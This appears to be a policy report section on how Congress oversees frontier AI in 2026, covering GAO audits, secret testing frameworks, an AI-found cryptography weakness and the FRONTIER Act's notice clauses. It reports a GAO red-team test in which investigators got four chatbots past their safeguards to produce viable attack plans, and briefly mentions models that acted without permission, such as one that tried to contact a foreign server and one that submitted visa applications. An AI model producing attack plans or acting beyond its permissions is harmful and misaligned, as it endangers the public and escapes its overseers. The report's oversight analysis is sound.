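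That figure comes from the review that a Senate committee ordered in 2024 and GAO published in October 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department reorganized the office. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during that gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

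GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, between June and August 2025. It asked each about a single use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

- In four cases, officials said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- In three cases, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
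- Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had started to.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO acknowledged that looking at ten of them cannot show how common these problems are. The answers also came from the people responsible for the systems, who may overstate how well the systems are monitored but have little reason to invent a weakness. The survey is therefore decent evidence that three offices had no clear plan for monitoring, but much weaker evidence that the other seven had a good one.

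In an answer relevant to frontier models, the Air Force complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. So even a very large customer could not always answer the questions in the data part of GAO's framework.

GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that the department address the office's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had also generally agreed with an earlier audit, which found that it had not properly defined its AI workforce and so could not say which jobs needed AI skills, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. But GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, so GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry them out.

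GAO could probably press harder as well. Its June 2026 update listed 53 priority recommendations for the Pentagon. GAO singled out military readiness, weapons purchases and financial management for attention, but not AI.

Neither recommendation addresses the new AI strategy that the department issued in January 2026, while GAO was still working on the review. The strategy stressed speed and defined Responsible AI as using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." This definition changes the office's purpose, though some people will think it sensible because the military answers to the law and not to a software company's terms of service. As a result, the department could write the charter, fill all ten positions and carry out both recommendations without making its AI any safer.

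### A covert test of four AI platforms

GAO's most widely reported work on AI was a test in spring 2026, in which its investigators tried to get ordinary AI products to help plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO did not need records from anyone to do this work.

GAO used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms that April according to usage statistics. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other economic damage. GAO reported the results under the letters A to D without identifying the platforms.

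All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged viable, each in under 12 hours. Their safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that these checks found some mistakes. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but was concerned that the platforms had assembled it into a workable plan within hours, a task that would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

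The companies mostly replied that they keep improving their safeguards. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic did not deny that persistent testers can make a model produce harmful material, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains," and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works on safety with each release. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO left sensitive details out of the report and shared its findings with companies that asked.

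Google's reply is fair but incomplete. The results were about seven months old when the public saw them in November. But a company that says its new model is better should be able to show this, and GAO's report gives it a good reason to do so.

The test showed that a motivated person could get past the safeguards on each of the four most popular platforms at least once. GAO ran the test only once per platform, so the results don't show how often this would happen. A platform whose safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten could produce the same result as one whose safeguards always fail.

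The four results together are a little more informative. If the safeguards had failed less than 47 percent of the time on average, the chance of all four failing would have been below 5 percent. So GAO probably wasn't just unlucky with products that nearly always resist this kind of effort. The results still don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, since GAO's investigators were persistent and most users will never try to get past the safeguards.

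Readers also cannot use the test to rank the companies. GAO withheld their names, two platforms faced a different scenario from the other two, and all four got the same result. The test does not measure how much time AI saves an attacker, because GAO did not time people doing the same task without AI.

More trials would help with most of this. Twenty attempts per platform on the same scenario would give a rough rate, and repeating them on each new model would show whether safeguards were improving. GAO would not need the companies' permission to do this, though the companies might suspend many of its accounts.

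The test also differs from GAO's attempts to buy radioactive material, which tested a regulator that could then change its own procedures. In the AI test, the safeguards belonged to private companies, and no federal agency had approved them. The test therefore gave Congress some information about AI developers but almost none about the agencies that are supposed to oversee them. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks. Her committee can ask the companies why their safeguards failed, but it will have more trouble identifying which official should have noticed.

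### Explaining AI to Congress

On November 20, two days after releasing the covert test, GAO published a technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*. It explains how AI has made cyberattacks faster, more precise and easier to run on a large scale. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

GAO reports that in February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. It also reports that in June investigators described attackers who used AI agents to look for new techniques and test malicious code against different security products. The February attack is probably more worrying for Congress, because it suggests that people who previously could not have run such an attack now can.

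AI also helps defenders, but GAO found that they struggle to test AI security tools and lack data and guidance on using them. Its policy options include expanding the environments where people can test these tools and developing ways to govern the tools so that organizations can adopt them safely.

A technology assessment is a good way to inform a senator, but it checks much less than an audit does. GAO took its examples from industry reporting, which covers only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to describe. Security companies know a lot about attacks, but they also sell protection against them. The examples show what attackers can do with AI, but not how often they do it.

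GAO's earlier study of how companies develop generative AI has a similar limit. GAO interviewed representatives of several leading developers and read company publications, such as white papers and model documentation. It found that developers commonly use benchmark tests, safety policies and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Congress can learn from this what developers say they do, but a company that ran a red-team exercise badly or ignored the results could still truthfully say that it uses red teaming.

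The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is a bit strong, because CAISI and the covert test are exceptions. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so its tests do little to help outsiders check a company's claims.

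### What GAO has not examined

GAO does not appear to have audited CAISI or any federal evaluation of a frontier model. It has examined the rules for agencies that use AI, the Pentagon's internal oversight and the safeguards on companies' products. Congress still has no independent account of how well the government tests the most capable models.

Nobody outside the executive branch has reported on whether CAISI's tests measure what they are supposed to. Nobody has traced CAISI's serious findings to see whether developers fixed the problems, or established how independent the center is. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. An auditor could find out whether that request changed which models the center tested or what it told their developers.

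NIST's AI Technology Evaluation also needs an audit. NIST announced this platform, which is separate from CAISI, in July 2026 and will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the test data private stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also stops outside researchers from noticing bad questions, so someone independent should check the data.

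GAO may have had ordinary reasons for not starting with CAISI. The center is young and tiny by federal standards, and it has changed its name twice. An audit would depend on the Commerce Department, which GAO's leaders have named as one of the least cooperative agencies.

The covert test is still a good place to start. GAO knows which platform produced which plan, and the makers of all four have testing agreements with CAISI. Auditors could ask CAISI whether it had tested the same models, what it had found and whom it had told. They would need CAISI's files and their own results, but no new access to the companies.

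CAISI may never have tested for the danger in GAO's scenarios, because it concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In that case, GAO could tell Congress that no federal agency had the job of checking for it. If CAISI had tested for it and found the safeguards adequate, GAO would have a reason to examine CAISI's methods. If CAISI had found the same weakness months earlier, GAO could ask to see the memo.

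## What Congress was told about frontier AI in 2026

GAO had not audited the government's testing of frontier models, so in 2026 Congress had to rely on what officials and companies chose to tell it. Members may have learned a given fact in secret, in public, or not at all. Outsiders can easily recognize what Congress was told in public, but they have difficulty telling whether members were told something in secret or not told at all, because members cannot repeat secrets and officials rarely disclose that they have told Congress nothing.

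### A framework that only some have read

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until August 1 to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. On August 3 the White House said the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it.

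Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, which contains rules for testing their own products. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, mostly had not. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favored the large companies, and described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published. It is unclear whether any member of Congress had read a version of it.

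The administration classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. This is easy to defend, because a foreign government that saw the benchmarks would learn which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer that knew the thresholds could design a model to stay just below them.

But the framework is not classified, as Constantin points out. Officials could give it to a senator's staff, who wouldn't need clearances or a secure room to read it. They could also publish the parts that explain who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the tests secret.

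The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The act lets agencies withhold internal advice, but a finished framework hardly qualifies, and the exemption would not apply to a request from Congress.

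### Letters and a request for a briefing

In August, lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc," according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). AI companies had made the same complaint in July. *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models because of export controls, and that OpenAI had avoided public measures but made significant changes at the government's request before releasing GPT-5.6.

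The OpenAI case is harder for Congress to oversee because an informal request, unlike a formal order, may involve no document that members can ask for and no legal power whose use they can question. Members might therefore not know which danger officials found or whether the changes removed it.

On September 14 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing of all senators. FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists his three subjects:

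- how the administration tests frontier models before release and judges severe risks
- how it keeps advanced chips and other technology from China
- how it would protect hospitals, water systems, power grids and other services from AI-enabled attacks.

Schumer complained that the framework was not public and said Congress might have to act if the administration did not. In his statement, he gave no date for the briefing and did not say which officials should attend.

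It is unclear whether the briefing has taken place or, if it has, how much the senators learned. As a member of the Gang of Eight, Schumer could already receive some classified information that most senators cannot. His request therefore shows that he wanted officials to explain themselves to the other 99 senators, but not that he knew nothing himself.

Ten days later, Republican Senator Todd Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio seeking formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). These discussions would improve the White House's knowledge of AI, but Congress would benefit only if somebody passed the information on.

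*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators asked the administration how much companies had influenced the still-unpublished framework. The question is about the agencies, since a developer may properly suggest a testing rule but officials have to decide whether to accept it. Congress could answer much of it by comparing the draft the companies reviewed with the final version.

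Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, on November 17, as Greig and Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), warned that AI can find and exploit software flaws faster than many organizations can repair them. It gave four examples:

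- AI had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, software that millions of websites use.
- Banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them.
- Cyberattacks had caused large data leaks in Japan.
- A Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a security test.

All four examples were already public. The senators asked Clayton to bring together developers, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to improve defenses.

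Young and Rounds both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as does Ted Budd, the Republican who asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings. These senators have some of the strongest rights in Congress to classified information, but they still wrote public letters. The committee may not have been getting enough information, or the senators may have had it but been unable to cite it publicly when calling for action.

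Officials can ignore any of these letters. Democrats take over the Senate's committees in January, and some of the people who wrote the letters may then be able to issue subpoenas instead.

### Briefings from company heads

Companies also told Congress about their models directly. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models. Claims Journal reported that the meetings would partly cover how the models would affect work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was due in Washington a week earlier to promote a plan for an independent body to vet AI models.

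These meetings can help members a lot, because a developer knows about its next model months before the public does. But Altman and Hassabis also wanted particular policies, and they could choose what to mention. If Altman tells a member that a model is safe, the member has learned OpenAI's view and still needs to ask CAISI whether its testers agree.

It is also hard to establish afterwards what lawmakers heard. A mandated agency report leaves at least a dated document, but a private meeting with a chief executive may leave only a calendar entry, which members need not publish.

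### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He announced it on social media and did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

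No act of Congress created the task force. Five days before announcing it, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), under the president's general authority. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* says the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. A president can make officials work together without a statute, but without one the task force has only the powers its members already hold in their own agencies.

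The task force adopted a charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure; biological dangers and tools with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability." Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that new laws and rules did not come up at the meeting.

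Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated."

The task force does not appear to have a comparable duty to notify Congress. Even if a company reports a dangerous failure within a day, the warning could stay inside the executive branch indefinitely.

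Two existing laws might help a little. One makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that Congress and its committees receive national intelligence, according to Counsel Stack's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. The legal definition is broad and includes information from any source about threats to the United States. A report that foreign spies had stolen a model would probably count, but one about stray visa applications might not.

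The other law, a 1972 act on advisory committees, applies to the science advisers. Their council exists to advise the president, as The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) explains, so their report will go to the president first. The law requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress within a year what the government will do about the recommendations in such a council's public reports. AI can change a lot in that time, and the duty would not apply if the report stayed secret.

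Committees can invite or subpoena members of the task force, but responsibility for them is scattered.

| Member | Role | Committees that oversee the member's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chairs the task force | The two intelligence committees |
| Emil Michael | Builds the reporting system for companies | The two armed services committees |
| Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Helps run a working group on an accord that AI company heads signed | Mainly the two homeland security committees and House Oversight |
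| Scott Bessent | Member | The tax and banking committees of each chamber |
| JD Vance | Member | None in practice |

Clayton leads an agency that Congress created, so he would find it hard to refuse to appear at a hearing. He could still decline to discuss his advice to the president. Presidents of both parties have argued that their closest White House advisers do not have to testify at all.

The choice of Clayton as chair also affects who in Congress hears about the task force's work, because his office answers mainly to the intelligence committees. The commerce committees, which know the most about CAISI, could stop hearing about any work the task force takes over from it. GAO might also be unable to follow that work, because the rules on its access to intelligence agencies could limit what it sees in Clayton's files.

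Cairncross may be the easiest official to hold to a deadline, because the law that created his post requires an annual report to Congress on cyber threats, including those from new technologies. His office refused to release the framework documents, so a committee could reasonably ask him to describe the framework in the next report.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December an actual discovery tested these arrangements. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects messages, payments and other data online. The companies told the government before they told the public.

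On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Eight technology companies joined the U.S. call for organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately, after private briefings reported in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," said Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, one of the eight.

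The administration, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their statements to calm people after several days of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but recommended a faster switch to newer encryption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). They will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

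It is not clear when Congress heard.

| Who | When they knew | How they found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Before the government | Their models found the weaknesses |
| The NSA | By December 2 | AI companies told it |
| Other large technology companies | By December 2 | Private briefings |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | By early December | The US briefed it, as The Record reported |
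| The intelligence committees | Unknown before December 2 | Possibly a secret briefing |
| Most other members of Congress | Probably December 2 | The public warning |

The letter from Cantwell and Rounds shows how little outsiders can infer about what Congress was told. They wrote to Clayton about AI and cybersecurity 15 days before the NSA's warning, and none of their four examples concerned encryption. Rounds may not have known about the weaknesses, but if the Intelligence Committee had heard about them in secret, he would have had to leave them out of the letter.

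There were good reasons to tell few people at first. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third group could probably find them too. That group would know where to look if it learned even the name of the affected algorithm. Members of Congress cannot repair encryption, and every briefing adds some risk of a leak.

However, Congress could have been told that a serious weakness existed without learning how to exploit it. Members could then have asked which federal systems were exposed and whether agencies needed more money to replace them. They also had reason to watch the NSA closely, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. An agency with both jobs may be tempted to keep a weakness secret longer than the public would want.

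### If an agency had found the weaknesses

If the NSA had discovered the weaknesses while trying to break codes, that would almost certainly have counted as intelligence work. The NSA would then have had to keep the two intelligence committees informed, though the law sets no fixed deadline. A 2019 law also requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the committees yearly counts of the security flaws that agencies review and disclose. Those counts might have included the weaknesses, but only as one or two more in a total.

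If NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, had found the flaws, it would probably have had no duty to notify Congress. Agencies must tell Congress about a major cyber incident within seven days, but that rule doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

So the law would have guaranteed less than one might expect, even for a government discovery. The company discovery became partly a government matter once the NSA had the details. If the NSA's codebreakers checked the companies' results, the agency arguably had to tell the intelligence committees about that work. The committees could also demand the material, but only if they knew it existed.

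The law is less clear about what the NSA did next. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime." Asking an American company to delay a model is not obviously intelligence work, so the NSA might have no duty to tell even the intelligence committees. This matters more for congressional oversight than the mathematics does, because an agency that delays a product is using power over a company, and Congress should know whether any law gave it that power and whether the company could refuse.

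A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled a public hearing on encryption risks for December 10. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses from two cybersecurity companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. They can explain how exposed the country's infrastructure is, but none represents the NSA, Clayton's office, Anthropic or OpenAI. None can therefore tell members from direct knowledge when the government learned of the weaknesses or what it asked the companies to do.

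The intelligence committees could clear up part of this by publishing the date they first heard about the weaknesses, without revealing any secrets about them.

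## Reporting and audit clauses in frontier AI bills

No law clearly entitles Congress to know when officials press a company to hold back a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create such a right for one kind of decision, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The clauses below come from the July version, which Trahan has since revised.

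### Who reports to whom

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), most information would flow from companies to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. What a company must report depends on its size:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the under secretary about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours.
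- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the under secretary licenses.

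According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time so that the company could not edit it first.

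Congress would get much less. By January 1, 2028, and every year after, the under secretary would send it "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents the department had reviewed. Such incidents include thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), losses of control, and deaths or damage from a catastrophe. If thieves stole one company's model and another company lost control of two, Congress might read that there had been one theft and two losses of control, but it would not know which companies to contact.

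Anonymity is also hard to provide when only a few companies train such models. Almost any detail about an incident could identify the developer, so a cautious official might remove everything but the totals.

State attorneys general would have better access than Congress because they could sign up to receive the individual incident reports and the IVOs' assessments. The Senate Commerce Committee would have no right to receive them, although it would oversee the department that collects them.

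The bill exempts the IVOs' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, along with any supporting material the department holds. A company will probably hand over more if its rivals cannot request the material. In return, the company must publish a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days and justify what it removed. The under secretary and the attorneys general can ask for a review of a redaction they consider excessive, but the bill gives Congress and the public no such right. It also does not specify what the company must do if the under secretary finds a redaction excessive.

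The exemption does not apply to Congress, but a committee would have to ask for an assessment, because no clause sends it one.

### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The risk must be that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

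Suppose the secretary reads the memo about the water utilities and orders the developer not to release the model. This first order is provisional, which means the secretary can issue it before making a full written finding. The table shows the latest dates the bill allows if the secretary issues and serves the order on the same day.

| Day | What happens | What the four committees learn | What officials must publish |
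|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the order | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 3 | Notice to Congress is due | The order, its preliminary basis and any technical assessment | Nothing |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 40 | The decision is due, if the developer asked on day 10 | Nothing new, unless the order changes | Nothing, unless the secretary rescinds the order |
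| 45 | The order lapses, or a final order replaces it | Nothing new yet | The final order, with no deadline |
| 48 | Notice of a final order is due | The secretary's full written finding | Nothing more |
| 52 | Notice of a lapse is due | That the order lapsed, and why | Nothing |

An order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, so it can end sooner if the developer moves quickly. If the developer applied on day 2 and the secretary decided on day 20, the order would lapse on day 27 unless a final order replaced it. If the secretary decided on day 40, the order would still lapse on day 45, leaving only five days to issue a final order.

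A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. Each renewal requires another notice to Congress within three days.

The notice on day 3 is particularly important because courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. Until then, the four committees are the only outsiders the secretary has to explain the order to. The notice must be unclassified "to the maximum extent practicable," so members could question the secretary about most of it at a public hearing. If the secretary gave the developer no warning, the notice must include the reason.

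However, the secretary could also let a provisional order lapse without telling the public. The secretary must publish a written explanation when rescinding an order, but not when a provisional order lapses. Missing the deadline for the hearing decision would have the same effect. The secretary cannot issue a final order before making that decision or after the provisional order has lapsed, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer could then release the model, and the public might never learn that the government had thought it could cause a catastrophe.

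Some delay in telling the public is sensible, because the order could help attackers until the utilities repair their software. But the bill could require the secretary to publish lapsed orders after, say, 90 days. It should also set a deadline for publishing final orders. As written, the secretary could issue one on day 45 and publish it on day 134, the day before it expires.

The public would probably learn about a lapsed order eventually. At least every six months, the secretary must send the four committees a report that lists every order, including those that lapsed, and the results of hearings and lawsuits. The Government Publishing Office would normally post this report on its website one or two months after Congress received it, so the public might learn about a lapsed order some eight months late.

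None of these deadlines has a penalty, so a secretary who sends the notice on day 30 instead of day 3 would face only complaints from the committees. By contrast, a developer that violates an emergency order can owe $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Decisions not to act

Congress would hear about the orders the secretary issues, but the bill would do much less about a case like the shelved memo, in which nobody issued an order.

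An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, so neither the developer nor the department chooses whether to report the risk. But the secretary has no deadline to respond and no duty to tell Congress about the referral. A secretary could decide that the IVO was exaggerating and do nothing. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive IVOs' referrals might learn of it before any senator did.

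The bill does not mention CAISI. If the center's testers made the discovery, they would not have the IVO's duty to refer it to the secretary. The model had not yet harmed anyone or escaped control, so the discovery would not count as a critical safety incident and could also be missing from the yearly report to Congress.

Congress would also not learn of orders that were threatened but never issued. The secretary must normally warn the developer before issuing a provisional order and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the developer does so, the secretary issues no order, and the bill does not clearly require the secretary to report what happened. This could be the best possible result, but Congress would not know how often it happened or whether anyone had checked the fix.

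To try to stop officials from bypassing its procedure, the bill makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction on that ground. But a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to accept an informal request, and officials could give a different reason for a restriction, such as export control. Congress would not learn about either from the notices.

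One more clause would fix most of this by requiring the secretary to tell the committees about each referral within seven days, including whether it came from an IVO or a federal testing team and what the department had decided to do. The clause could also require the semiannual report to include the number of warnings that led developers to make changes. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is a high standard, which should answer any objection from the department that false alarms would overwhelm the committees. If IVOs did make dozens of such referrals a year, Congress would want to know.

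### Which committees are missing

The notices would go to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the judiciary committees of both chambers. The list does not include the House Science Committee, which oversees CAISI's parent agency and received the bill, or the intelligence, homeland security, armed services and appropriations committees.

Omitting the intelligence committees would matter most when the notice has a classified annex. If the secretary based the order on a secret NSA test, the annex would go to committees with few cleared staff. The intelligence committees, which have the most experience with NSA secrets, would have no right to it under this bill. The homeland security committees would be better placed to ask whether anyone had warned the water utilities.

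But adding the intelligence, armed services or appropriations committees as recipients of the semiannual report could take it off the public website, because reports to those committees are exempt from posting. The drafters could avoid this by adding the committees only to the three-day notice, or by requiring the secretary to publish an unclassified version of the semiannual report.

The Senate would also lose a chance to ask questions before the system started, because the secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security without Senate confirmation. This official would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports. Most under secretaries must have a confirmation hearing, where senators can obtain promises about what the nominee will share with Congress.

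### What GAO would examine

Section 7 requires GAO to report annually on the market for IVOs. GAO would count the licensed organizations, assess whether they can meet demand, and look for barriers that keep new ones out. It would also evaluate how independent IVOs are from the AI industry and recommend ways to protect that independence.

These questions are worth asking because each IVO would depend on fees from the company it assesses. There are only a few very large developers, so losing one client could ruin an IVO. GAO could start with the department's files, since the bill requires the under secretary to make IVOs disclose their funding.

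But GAO would have little to describe in its first reports. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. Even if the under secretary licensed an IVO that day, the very large developers would have another year to hire one, and the IVO's first assessment might come six months later, in February 2029. GAO's first report would be due in March 2028, before any developer had to have an IVO, and its second in March 2029.

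The bill requires GAO to audit the private companies that check AI developers, but not the decisions of the Commerce Department, which supervises both. GAO would not have to examine whether the secretary ignored referrals, let orders lapse without good reason, or missed deadlines for telling Congress. A committee could still request such an audit, but it would have lower priority than the yearly report on the market.

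The bill gives GAO no access to developers' or IVOs' records either. GAO could read the assessments in the department's files, but not the underlying test logs unless the department had asked for copies.

Congress could solve this by adding the Comptroller General to the officials who can see developers' and IVOs' supporting materials. The bill already requires developers and IVOs to keep these materials for at least five years and to show them to the under secretary and the attorney general on request. With this small amendment, GAO could subpoena the materials and check the reported test results against the logs.

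### How the other bills compare

The FRONTIER Act was the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Institute for Law & AI says the draft took months of negotiation and that Trahan decided to support it after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities. The two members turned part of the draft into a bill in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject.

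The bill then slowed. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

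*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists Trahan's revised version as one of three serious frontier bills now under consideration. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would examine the models. An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would also have given Commerce oversight of frontier AI. Mitt Romney introduced it in December 2024, and Maggie Hassan, who later asked GAO for its covert test of AI platforms, cosponsored it.

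The last column of the table gives the decision that a notice clause in each bill most needs to cover.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check the models | What Congress would most need to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan is still negotiating with Obernolte | IVOs | Referrals the secretary did not act on |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators' warnings that their superiors overruled |
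| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | IVOs, before the government approves a release | Approvals despite a bad assessment |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developers, with voluntary federal tests | Incidents reported to CAISI, and its response |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Expired in January 2025 | A new office in Commerce | Models the office allowed despite doubts |

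Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Under such a system, the most dangerous mistake would be to approve a model that should have been stopped. The FRONTIER Act's notice clause covers only orders that stop or restrict a model, so if the same clause were used here, Congress would not be notified of mistaken approvals. The notice should cover approvals that went against an IVO's advice or that came with conditions the company had yet to meet.

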